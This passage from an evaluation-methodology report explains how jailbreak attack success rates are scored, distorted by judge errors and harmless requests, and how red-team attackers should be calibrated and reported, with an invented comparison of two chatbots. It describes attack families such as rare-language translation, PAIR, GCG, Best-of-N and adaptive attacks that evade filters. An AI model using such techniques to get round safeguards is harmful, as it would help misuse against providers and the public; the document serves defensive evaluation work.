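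Cisco's researchers chose many of the prompts because they were difficult, and the analysis used the success labels without rechecking them. The conversation test was also fairly small, with about 97 conversations per model and nearly five attacks in each. Attacks within one conversation are unlikely to be independent. Small differences, such as that between Opus 4.5 (11.16%) and GPT-5.4 Mini (12.18%), are therefore not evidence that one model is safer.

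The two Grok results are easier to interpret because they come from one model under the same tests. Turning on its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, roughly halved the attack success rate in conversations. A customer who chose the faster setting, with reasoning off, would have had a much more vulnerable product.

In Cisco's data, the choice of model mattered more than the attacker's general approach. Averaged over all models, success rates ranged from 20.04% for Crescendo to 29.89% for role-play. For each of the five approaches, success rates on the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart. But the five approaches came from one team and had similar budgets, so they differed in strength far less than Trajectory Labs' ready-made attacks differed from Rehberger's targeted one.

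## How scoring, test requests and chance distort the figure

A higher ASR doesn't always mean a stronger attacker. The judge may misclassify more responses to one attack than to another, some test requests may be harmless, and a second run of the same attack may give a different result. Any of these can make a target look more or less vulnerable than it is.

### Three ways of scoring eight attacks

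In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B) with the same 50 requests. They scored the responses in three ways:

- Keyword matching counts any response that contains no listed refusal phrase as a success.
- A classifier that Huang and colleagues had trained on human preferences gives each response a risk score, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success.
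- An AI judge, Qwen3-30B, follows the written instructions of StrongREJECT, a published method for checking whether a jailbroken answer is useful. It decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5.

The AI judge's ratings give a score of

(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8,

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A score above 0.5 counts as a success, so the two ratings must add up to at least 7. The table shows average success rates over the three models.

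| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and last under the AI judge. This attack puts the request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic and translates the response back. In 31 of 50 responses, Vicuna only translated the request into English. Keyword matching counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it gives no help with the request.

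The classifier was stricter than the AI judge on some attacks and more lenient on others. It counted no successes for DeepInception, where the AI judge counted 56 in 150 cases, but far more successes than the AI judge for translation. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels, so they can't say which was wrong in each case. The AI judge may also have been biased towards two of the attacks, because the model used as the judge also wrote the persuasive prompts and guided PAIR's search.

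Keyword matching can also understate success, for instance when a harmful answer includes an apology or a warning. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which one persuasion attack had an ASR of 0% on every model when scored by keyword matching, but up to 43% on GPT models when scored by another judge.

The attack settings also changed the ranking, even with the same judge. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% and DeepInception scored 32%. Nguyen and colleagues then cut the rewriting attack from five searches to one and let DeepInception generate five responses instead of one. The rewriting attack's score fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%. With 50 requests, the margin of error on each rate is at most about 14 points, so the choice of requests doesn't explain the reversal. But cutting the searches reduced the number of starting points as well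 as the number of attempts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of attempts.

A third experiment separates a real effect of repetition from a scoring error. The researchers sent each unaltered request to Llama 2 7B 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, an ordinary setting. With one response per request, none had succeeded under any scoring procedure. With 100, the ASR was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the AI judge. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated about 42%. Repetition therefore made the model fail on many requests, but more than half of the apparent rise under keyword matching was probably false. Keyword matching counted some incoherent responses as successes because they contained words from the request.

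### How a judge's errors change the rate

Let a be the true success rate, meaning the share of responses that really meet the criterion. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes add TPR × a to the reported rate, and failures add FPR × (1 − a), so

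expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally vulnerable systems can get different scores from a judge that is equally accurate on both. Suppose the true rate is 50% for each system, and the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on system A, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on system B. It classifies about 80% of responses correctly on each system, but the expected ASR is 46% for A and 60% for B.

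The same judge can overstate a low rate and understate a high one. The expected ASR equals the true rate a when a is FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 75% for system B. B's expected ASR would be about 31% if its true rate were 1%, and 90% if its true rate were 100%.

If the error rates are the same for two attackers, the formula gives a reported difference of

(TPR − FPR) × (a₁ − a₂).

The first factor is below 1 for any imperfect judge, so a real difference looks smaller when the judge has the same error rates on both sets of responses. Scoring errors can falsely put one set ahead only if those rates differ between the sets.

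Judges often distort the figure. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a test in which a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%, so which model looks safer depends on the judge. Both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge frequently mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for compliance.

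An evaluator who knows the error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, using responses labelled by people to estimate both error rates. For system B, the correction gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%, which is the correct figure.

The correction can make a comparison less accurate if the evaluator measures the error rates on one system and reuses them for another. Applying system A's error rates to system B gives (0.60 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16), or 73%, which widens the false gap between the systems from 14 points to 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which two models answered biology exam questions and the corrected estimate, using shared error rates, indicated with high confidence that the less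 accurate model was the more accurate one. The judge could tell right answers from wrong ones much better for one model than for the other.

False negatives matter most when a test reports no successes. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure in a company's transaction agents. Those failures were lapses in quality rather than successful attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks. If a judge misses 80% of successes, 720 runs with no reported success are compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, compared with 0.4% if the judge misses none. If nobody has measured how many successes the judge misses, a reported 0% sets no upper limit on the true rate.

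### False successes accumulate with attempts

False successes add up over repeated attempts in the same way as real ones. If every response is harmless and the judge makes independent mistakes, the chance of at least one false success in k responses is

1 − (1 − FPR)ᵏ.

If a judge has a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it wrongly records at least one successful attack is 63% over 100 harmless responses. With an FPR of 0.1%, the chance is 63% over 1,000. A judge that rarely errs on single responses can therefore make a completely safe model look vulnerable to an attacker who makes many attempts. In practice, mistakes aren't fully independent, because a judge that misreads one response will often misread similar ones. The false successes may then be concentrated in a few goals.

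Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, looked for this effect with 6,642 human labels. They collected responses from four open models under five attacks, including Best-of-N, PAIR and GCG, and compared the verdicts of four automatic judges with the human labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. On some requests, they were nearly unanimous but wrong.

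In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate before correction. Multiplying each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people considered harmful moved Best-of-N to last place. This correction can lower the rate too much when a goal has several flagged responses, because the attack succeeds if any one of them is harmful. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

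The study's sample was also unusually hard to judge. People labelled only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge recognises. The study therefore measures false alarms but provides little evidence about successful attacks that a judge misses. The rate of false alarms is also unclear, because the study's counts imply that 78% of the flagged responses were harmless, but its percentages give that figure for the harmful ones.

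An attacker that receives the judge's scores can make the problem worse by learning to produce responses that the judge scores highly. Schwinn and colleagues found that human ratings of harmfulness did not rise consistently as the attacks progressed.

### When the same response gets different verdicts

An AI judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) gives the example of ten responses, seven clearly harmful and three that the judge calls harmful half the time. The measured ASR could be anywhere from 70% to 100% by chance.

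One study tested Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two versions of Meta's Llama Guard 3 as judges. When an attack counted as successful only if ten verdicts in a row were "harmful", the attack success rate was 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict. PAIR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The order of the attacks stayed the same, with PAIR ahead of TAP and TAP ahead of Best-of-N.

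The judge's temperature caused the decline in attack success rate (ASR). At temperature 0, ten verdicts gave the same ASR as one. At temperature 1, the share of attacks judged successful in all ten verdicts was 15 to 54 percentage points lower, with the largest drop for Crescendo, from 86% to 32%. The paper's summary says this effect inflates the ASR, but its results show that the ten-verdict rate fell.

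Requiring ten unanimous verdicts is a very strict test that can also reject real successes, so these drops don't measure the number of false ones. A judge that correctly recognises a harmful response 90% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time. The ten-verdict rate can therefore easily be too low, even though the single-verdict rate may be too high.

Rerunning an attack with new random choices changed the attack success rate by up to 20 percentage points in most cases, and by up to 50 for Best-of-N with the larger judge. Monteuuis and colleagues attribute part of that spread to a test set of ten prompts, where one changed result moves the rate by ten points. But their paper also lists the number of prompts as 1,000, so it is unclear how much of the spread comes from the small sample.

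Models differ in how much randomness remains at a temperature of zero. The same researchers repeatedly sent ordinary questions to two commercial models at that setting. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical answers 98.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 58.5% of the time.

### When evaluators disagree

Companies often test models with vulnerability scanners, programs that send a large set of known attacks and report an ASR for each type. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined Garak, a widely used open-source scanner. They ran 25 categories of attack three times on each of three models at temperature zero and collected about 23,000 responses. They scored each response with both Garak's own evaluators, which mostly look for fixed text patterns, and the language model Grok 4.1.

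The two scores differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on most responses in six. In the Misleading category, they differed on 97%. The attacks and responses were identical, so only the evaluator could account for these differences.

To find out which evaluator was right, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, check the 22 unstable categories. GPT-5.2 agreed with Garak's evaluators on 72% of responses and with Grok on 89%. Garak's evaluators did better than Grok in four categories, so replacing every fixed rule with an AI judge would have made some results worse. The researchers estimate that the choice of evaluator can shift an ASR by up to 33 percentage points in either direction.

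Another language model, GPT-5.2, measured the 89% accuracy, and it may share some of Grok's mistakes. As a check, the first author labelled 200 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. In ten of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 had counted the response as a successful attack and the author had not.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI judges tend to call safe responses unsafe. The benchmark sends models the same 264 requests with and without known jailbreaks, and its main result is the difference between the percentages of responses judged unsafe. Across eight open models, the judges marked 11.08% of responses as unsafe without an attack and 18.65% with one. Subtracting the first figure from the second removes only the false positives that occur equally often in both conditions.

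For three of the larger models, the rate was lower under attack than without it. These models may have detected the jailbreaks and refused them, or failed to process the altered requests correctly, or the judges may have scored some responses wrongly. Maple and colleagues also couldn't always reproduce published success rates, partly because studies define success differently. Some count any response that isn't a refusal, others require a real attempt to answer, and others require an answer that achieves the harmful purpose.

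People don't agree perfectly about such responses either. Nine reviewers labelled 40 responses for the benchmark. Their reliability score, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.88 for the final verdict, 0.63 for whether a response gave practical help and 0.54 for whether it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable.

### Requests that break no rule

A test with harmless requests doesn't measure a model's vulnerability, even if the judge scores every response correctly. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, ten for each of 16 kinds of violation. Without any jailbreak, models complied with 31% to 52% of them, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read some of the requests and found that the adult-content category included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies forbids.

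They then compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. One request clearly violated the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Several asked only whether the model could do something, such as help build a lobbying tool. Llama 3 refused the one clear violation. Chu and colleagues had reported an ASR of over 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as evidence that jailbreaks defeat an explicit prohibition.

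If a share v of the requests is harmless and the model always answers them, the reported rate is

v + (1 − v) × a,

where a is now the true rate on the harmful requests. With v at 20%, an attacker who improves from 5% to 50% appears to improve from 24% to 60%. Harmless requests therefore make weak attackers look stronger and hide part of the difference between weak and strong ones.

This problem also affects the repeated-sampling baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues used the same 160 requests when they found that 50 attempts raised the ASR of unaltered requests from 31% to 83%. A model will usually answer a harmless request the first time, so such requests probably explain more of the initial 31% than of the rise to 83%.

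Comparisons between topics are even weaker, because nobody has matched the difficulty of requests across them. A model may fail more often on political requests than on requests about crime only because the political ones were easier to answer.

### Which attacker effects survive

Scoring errors alone changed the translation attack's result by 93 points, so a large difference between two attackers' results doesn't prove that one is stronger. Comparing them also requires looking at how the results were checked.

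| Comparison | ASR | Check on success | Could scoring or chance explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static injection and adaptive search, Meta SecAlign | 5% and 96% | AgentDojo's fixed rules | No |
| One plain request and 10,000 Best-of-N attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.6% and 78% | Automatic judge, then people read every flagged output | Only a small part |
| Six automated attacks and human experts, Circuit Breakers | 8% and 52% | People and GPT-4o confirmed each human success | Probably only a small part |
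| Search without and with knowledge of MELON | 76% and 95% | AgentDojo's fixed rules | Chance could explain some of it |
| TAP and Best-of-N after 100 calls, Llama 3.1 8B | 91.5% and 96.0% | Llama Guard 4 | Yes |

Nasr and colleagues' result for Meta SecAlign is the least likely to be distorted by scoring or chance. Scoring errors could explain it only if AgentDojo's rules wrongly counted the attack as successful in about nine of every ten scenarios under the search and almost none under the static injection. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because sampling error with 80 scenarios is at most about 11 percentage points. For similar reasons, neither is likely to explain the rise from 11% to 81% in the US government's agent-hijacking test. Rehberger's attack on Claude Code needed no judge, because he could see his code running.

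Results that rely on an automatic judge over many attempts are less reliable. Feng and colleagues reported that Best-of-N succeeded on 93% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini within 1,000 attempts, and Jailbreak-R1 on 99.97%. With that many attempts, even a very low false positive rate could account for much of either figure. Their forecasts may still be accurate, but they predict the success rate as measured by the judge, which may differ from the true rate.

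In *Fair ASR*, ReNeLLM scored 97% on gpt-oss-120b and Rainbow Teaming scored 0%, but both figures depend on Llama Guard 4 as the judge. The gap is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Methods with close scores in the study could easily change rank with another judge.

Judge errors are less likely to explain the link that Panfilov and colleagues found between an attacking model's general capability and its success. If the judge made the same errors for every attacker, they would have flattened the trend. To create the trend, the judge would have had to wrongly count more attacks as successful when the attacker was more capable, across hundreds of pairs of models. That could happen if capable attackers draw out longer and more convincing answers that contain nothing useful. The direction of the trend is therefore more reliable than its slope, which could change with a different judge.

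## How to calibrate and report attacker strength

Readers can compare two attack success rates only if they know how strong the attackers were. An evaluator therefore has to choose an attacker, check that it works and describe it well enough for others to interpret the result.

### Which attacker to assume

Nasr and colleagues want evaluators to assume an attacker who has ample computing power and knows how the defence works. They take this standard from cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker can break it within a very high limit on computation. They accept that a defence can work by increasing the resources an attack needs, but only if the attack then needs more than current technology can provide.

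Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that real attackers have limited budgets and choose attacks that are worth the cost. A defender should therefore try to make attacks too expensive for likely attackers, rather than impossible. Suppose one model writes a defamatory article on the first attempt and another only on the tenth. Both have an ASR@10 of 100%, although the second took ten times as much effort. Knight, Kritz and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, also want red teams to concentrate on what real attackers might do.

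The two sides agree on much. Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers, and Ehghaghi and colleagues accept that weak tests have made many defences look stronger than they are.

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on whether an attacker has to pay once or for every request. Suppose it costs $1,000 to find a working prompt. That is the price of each harmful answer if the prompt works for only one request, but a universal jailbreak that 10,000 people copy costs ten cents per person. Making the search ten times as expensive would deter many people from looking for single-use prompts, but would add only 90 cents per person for the universal jailbreak. Raising costs therefore protects best when attacks don't transfer between requests, or when the provider quickly finds and blocks shared jailbreaks.

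Cost-based tests also measure only the attacks the evaluator tried. A cheaper attack may exist, so the measured cost is an upper limit on what an attacker needs to spend. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no attacks adapted to a particular defence.

An attacker who can choose between methods will use the one that needs the least computation. Safety training raised the computation that PAIR needed to reach 50% risk on Qwen3-4B by 43%. The templates needed the least computation on both versions, and safety training raised that amount by only 16%. On the safety-trained version, the computation needed also varied about fivefold between types of harm, with cybercrime taking much less to elicit than harassment. An average can therefore hide a serious harm that takes little computation to elicit.

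The choice of attacker should follow from the safety claim.

| Safety claim | Attackers the test needs |
|---|---|
| Nobody can get this product to help with a given harm | Ample resources and full knowledge of the defences |
| The defence stops people who copy published jailbreaks | Published attacks with a small budget |
| An attack costs more than it is worth to the attacker | A strong red team that looks for the cheapest attack |
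| One model resists attacks better than another | The same attackers and budgets on both, at several levels of strength |
| A new version is safer than the old one | The old attackers, plus new ones adapted to each version |

No test can prove the claim in the top row, but one successful attack can refute it. The claim about cost also needs a strong red team, because a weak one may miss cheap attacks.

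AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes one way to use red teaming in an argument for safety. A red team estimates how much effort an attacker needs, and the developer puts that estimate into a model of real-world misuse. The conclusion also depends on how many people would try and how soon they would give up, which red teaming can't measure.

### Calibrating the attackers

Calibration means checking the attackers against known targets and simple methods before relying on their results. Evaluators can do it in eight steps:

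1. State the threat model. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends turning each rule in a usage policy into a requirement for the safeguards. A rule against using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The developer should add which kinds of attacker it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
2. Run a fixed panel of reference attackers on every target. The panel should cover several families, such as templates, random variation and a search led by a language model, because a single attack can reverse the ranking of two targets. Besides each attacker's own ASR, count the goals that at least one attacker achieved. If the panel includes stored attacks, take them from the most resistant models available, because those transfer best, as CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes.
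3. Confirm that each attacker succeeds on a weak target. All three attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues used reached 100% on the version of Tulu 3 with no safety training, so a low rate elsewhere was not due to broken code. This check can't distinguish a mediocre attacker from a good one, so a target of middling difficulty is a useful addition.
4. Include the repeated-sampling baseline. Send each unaltered request once, then as many times as the attackers may call the target, with the same temperature. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* points out that a high rate without any attack suggests unsuitable requests or a faulty scoring rule.
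5. Give the attackers the defence's details. Nasr and colleagues also advise researchers to try breaking their own defences by hand, since they are often best placed to find the weaknesses. Running the same attacker with and without the details shows how much of the protection depends on secrecy.
6. Raise the budget until the gains flatten. Set the rule in advance, for example to stop when doubling the number of calls adds less than two percentage points. A flat curve means that this attacker has little more to gain, but a different attacker may still succeed. If reaching that point costs too much, the evaluator can forecast the rest of the curve and label it as a forecast.
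7. Add expert human time. Experts should have the defence's details and the automated results, and spend part of their time on goals that every automated attacker failed to achieve. Each success there reveals something that the panel missed.
8. Check the judge on every combination of target and attack. People should read some responses that the judge counted as successes and some that it counted as failures. An error rate measured on 100 responses has a margin of error of up to about ten points. Two targets and four attackers make eight combinations, so even this rough check requires at least 800 human labels.

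The weak target and the unaltered requests add little to the cost of a test, so even a small team can include them. Expert hours and human labels cost much more. A team that can't afford them can still publish a useful result if it reports leaving them out and limits its claim to the automated attackers it ran.

### What to publish

Promptfoo, which makes red-teaming software, lists nine questions to ask about any published ASR, based largely on work by Chouldechova and colleagues. If a report doesn't answer them, Promptfoo recommends treating its ASR as "directional, not comparable". The checklist below covers most of these questions and adds details about the attacker.

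| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Target | Exact version, filters, developer's instructions, temperature and maximum response length |
| Attacker | Model and version, any special training, how often it refuses to attack, and what it knows about the defence |
| Attacker's instructions | The full text, or a description and the name of an outside body that holds the text |
| Target calls | The limit and the average per request |
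| Attacker calls | Calls to the attacking model and to any model that helps it |
| Human time | Hours worked, including on failed attacks, and the people's experience and tools |
| Stopping rule | When the attacker gives up, and whether it stops at the first success |
| Results | ASR at every budget up to the limit, for each attacker and type of harm, with the baseline |
| Uncertainty | A margin of error for the choice of requests, and the spread between complete reruns |
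| Judge | Success criterion, instructions and error rates for each target and attack |
| Untested routes | For example images, long conversations, other languages or further training of the model |

Teams also need to count calls the same way. In *Fair ASR*, He and colleagues count each response the target generates separately as one call, even when several are generated in one batch. When they average calls per request, they count a request that first succeeds on call b as b calls, and one that never succeeds as the full limit, B.

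Suppose 60 of 100 requests succeed on the fifth call and the other 40 never succeed, with a limit of 100. The average is

(60 × 5 + 40 × 100) / 100 = 43 calls.

Averaging only the successes would give five calls and make the target look much easier to break. The limit has to appear next to the average because the average depends on it. With a limit of 1,000 calls and no further successes, the average would be 403. Promptfoo also recommends reporting the median and 95th percentile of the number of attempts before a success, and the cost per success.

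Readers can't reconstruct the full ASR-budget curve from one point on it. Promptfoo gives a formula for estimating the success rate of a single attempt from the ASR after k attempts:

p ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR)^(1/k).

The formula holds only if every attempt has the same independent chance of success. In the earlier example where the chances of success followed a beta distribution, the ASR was 74% after 100 attempts. The formula converts this to a single-attempt rate of 1.3%, but the true rate was 9%.

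An attack success rate (ASR) is uncertain for several reasons. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may measure uncertainty badly or confuse different notions of performance.

To estimate the uncertainty about new requests, He and colleagues used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample from the tested requests, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the ASR each time. The spread of the recalculated rates gives the margin of error. The bootstrap doesn't measure how much an attack's result varies between runs, so evaluators also need complete reruns.

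### What official and shared standards require

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), describes the code as a voluntary tool for meeting those duties. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) contains several provisions about attackers for companies that sign:

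- When evaluators try to draw out everything a model can do, they must at least match the ability of the malicious users in the scenario under study.
- Companies must test their safeguards "under adversarial pressure", for example with jailbreaks, using at least state-of-the-art techniques. The more a company relies on a safeguard when it judges a risk acceptable, the more thorough the test has to be.
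- Evaluation teams must have enough time, staff and computation. The code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations.
- The teams must also have adequate access, which can include the model's internal states and the version with the fewest safeguards.

The code doesn't set a number of attempts or a budget for jailbreaks. It mentions varying "the strength of prompts", but only as one example of how a company might show that its results are accurate. It is much more specific about theft of a model's weights, where companies must plan for outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. Without a similar definition of the attacker for jailbreaks, two companies could both follow the code and still publish rates that nobody can compare.

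The reporting rules cover more of the checklist. *Safety & Security Chapter*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires companies to tell the EU's AI Office how they ran and scored each evaluation and what resources the evaluators had. They must also supply at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A company can also be required to update its report after a major improvement in evaluation methods, and much stronger attackers would presumably count as one.

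In Britain, AISI's principles set out five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve.
2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they work.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The evidence can come from red teams, fixed test sets or automated attacks, and AISI wants third parties to gather or assess some of it. The steps make the developer's assumptions visible, but they don't make different developers' rates comparable because they don't prescribe a standard attacker or a minimum budget.

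Much of the recent US guidance from NIST concerns benchmarks in general. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft guidance NIST AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026. It describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". CAISI's agent-hijacking study gives more specific advice on attackers. It recommends optimising attacks for the system under test, repeating attempts where a real attacker could, and reporting results separately for each attack goal.

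NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluators, published a best-practice document for evaluations in July. The document explicitly leaves out red-team testing of safeguards.

The shared benchmarks HarmBench and JailbreakBench standardise the requests and the judge but not the attackers' resources, as He and colleagues point out. Many studies that use them leave each attack at its original settings. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark also fixes the attacks, which makes results easier to compare across models but leaves out attackers who adapt.

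### Secrecy and ageing attackers

A complete description of an attacker can also help people misuse models. Nasr and colleagues still published their methods and examples of successful attacks, arguing that withholding them would be more dangerous because developers without strong public tests would keep releasing defences that only seem to work.

That argument is stronger for methods than for working prompts. Other researchers can test a new defence with a general search method, but a prompt that still works on a widely used product mainly helps people who want to misuse that product. Its developers can fix it if they receive the prompt privately.

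Evaluators can publish the attack's family, budget and results, and give the prompts only to the developer and a trusted outside body. CAISI, for example, arranged to receive data from Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest, including the contestants' attack strategies. An evaluator could also publish a cryptographic hash of the secret prompts, which is a short code calculated from the file. Changing the text would change the hash, so an auditor who later receives the file can confirm that it is the original.

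Official documents take a similar approach. AISI suggests that developers share their full justification with relevant third parties and perhaps publish a redacted version. Under the EU code, companies publish summaries where necessary and may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal trade secrets. The code also says that a company that gives outside evaluators access for monitoring a released model can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

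When the attack prompts are redacted, readers have a harder time detecting a weak attacker, so the results on the weak target and the baseline matter more. Publishing those results gives outsiders little help in attacking the product.

Reference attackers become less useful over time, as developers train new models on known attacks and better attacking models appear. A provider may also change or withdraw a commercial attacking model. He and colleagues used attacking models with public weights, partly to avoid depending on a provider's safety filters. Evaluators can also store such models and run them again years later.

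The test set can change as well. CAISI staff spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and adding attack goals such as mass phishing, so reports of AgentDojo results should include the version number.

When a team replaces a reference attacker, it should run the old and new attackers on both the old and new targets at least once. Suppose the old attacker's success rate falls from 40% on last year's model to 10% on this year's, while the new attacker succeeds 60% of the time on this year's. To interpret the drop, the team needs the new attacker's success rate on last year's model. If that rate is 90%, both attackers show an improvement. If it is also 60%, the developer may only have fixed the weaknesses that the old attacker used.

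### A worked report

In the following invented report, an evaluator compares two chatbots, Cedar and Willow, on the same 200 harmful requests. Cedar has a filter that blocks suspicious-looking text, and Willow relies on its training to refuse. A random-variation attacker scrambles each request without using feedback from failed attempts. An adaptive attacker is a capable language model that is given a description of how each defence works and revises its prompts based on the responses.

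| Attacker | Target calls per request | Cedar | Willow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered request | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Unaltered request | 100 | 6% | 17% |
| Random variation | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Random variation | 100 | 18% | 52% |
| Adaptive | 100 | 71% | 58% |
| Adaptive | 400 | 73% | 59% |
| Random variation or adaptive | 100 each | 76% | 69% |

On an old model without safety training, random variation succeeded on 98% of requests and the adaptive attacker on 100%, so both attackers work. A person confirmed at least one harmful response for every success in the table, so false alarms can't have raised the rates, though the rates could be too low if the judge missed some successes.

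With one attempt, random variation succeeds on eight requests for each model. The margin of error on the difference is about four percentage points, so the test can't distinguish the models at this budget. After 100 attempts, Cedar looks safer by 34 points, with a margin of error of about nine.

The adaptive attacker reverses the order. It writes ordinary sentences, which Cedar's filter doesn't recognise as suspicious. Its success rate is 13 points higher on Cedar than on Willow, again with a margin of error of about nine points. Three complete runs with 100 calls gave 69% to 73% for Cedar and 56% to 60% for Willow, and the table shows the middle run. Quadrupling the budget added only one or two points, so this attacker had nearly reached its limit on both models.

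Using both methods works better than using either alone. The combined rates are 76% and 69%, a difference within the margin of error. Two experts then spent 20 hours on each model, attacking 20 requests on which both automated attackers had failed. They succeeded on six for Cedar and nine for Willow. Both models are therefore more vulnerable than the combined rates suggest, and the difference between six and nine could easily be due to chance.

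The data support this claim: "On these 200 requests, with 100 target calls each, random variation succeeded more often on Willow (52%) than on Cedar (18%). An adaptive attacker that knew the defences succeeded more often on Cedar (71%) than on Willow (58%). We did not test images, other languages or multi-turn conversations."

These results do not support the claim that "Cedar is safer than Willow because it blocks 82% of jailbreak attempts." Cedar withstood 100 attempts by the weaker attacker on 82% of requests, which is different from blocking 82% of attempts, and it withstood the adaptive attacker on only 29% of requests. The evaluator can't call Willow safer either, because the combined attackers' results did not distinguish the two models. A company whose users mostly copy simple scrambling attacks might still reasonably prefer Cedar, but it would need evidence about its users, which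 the table does not provide.
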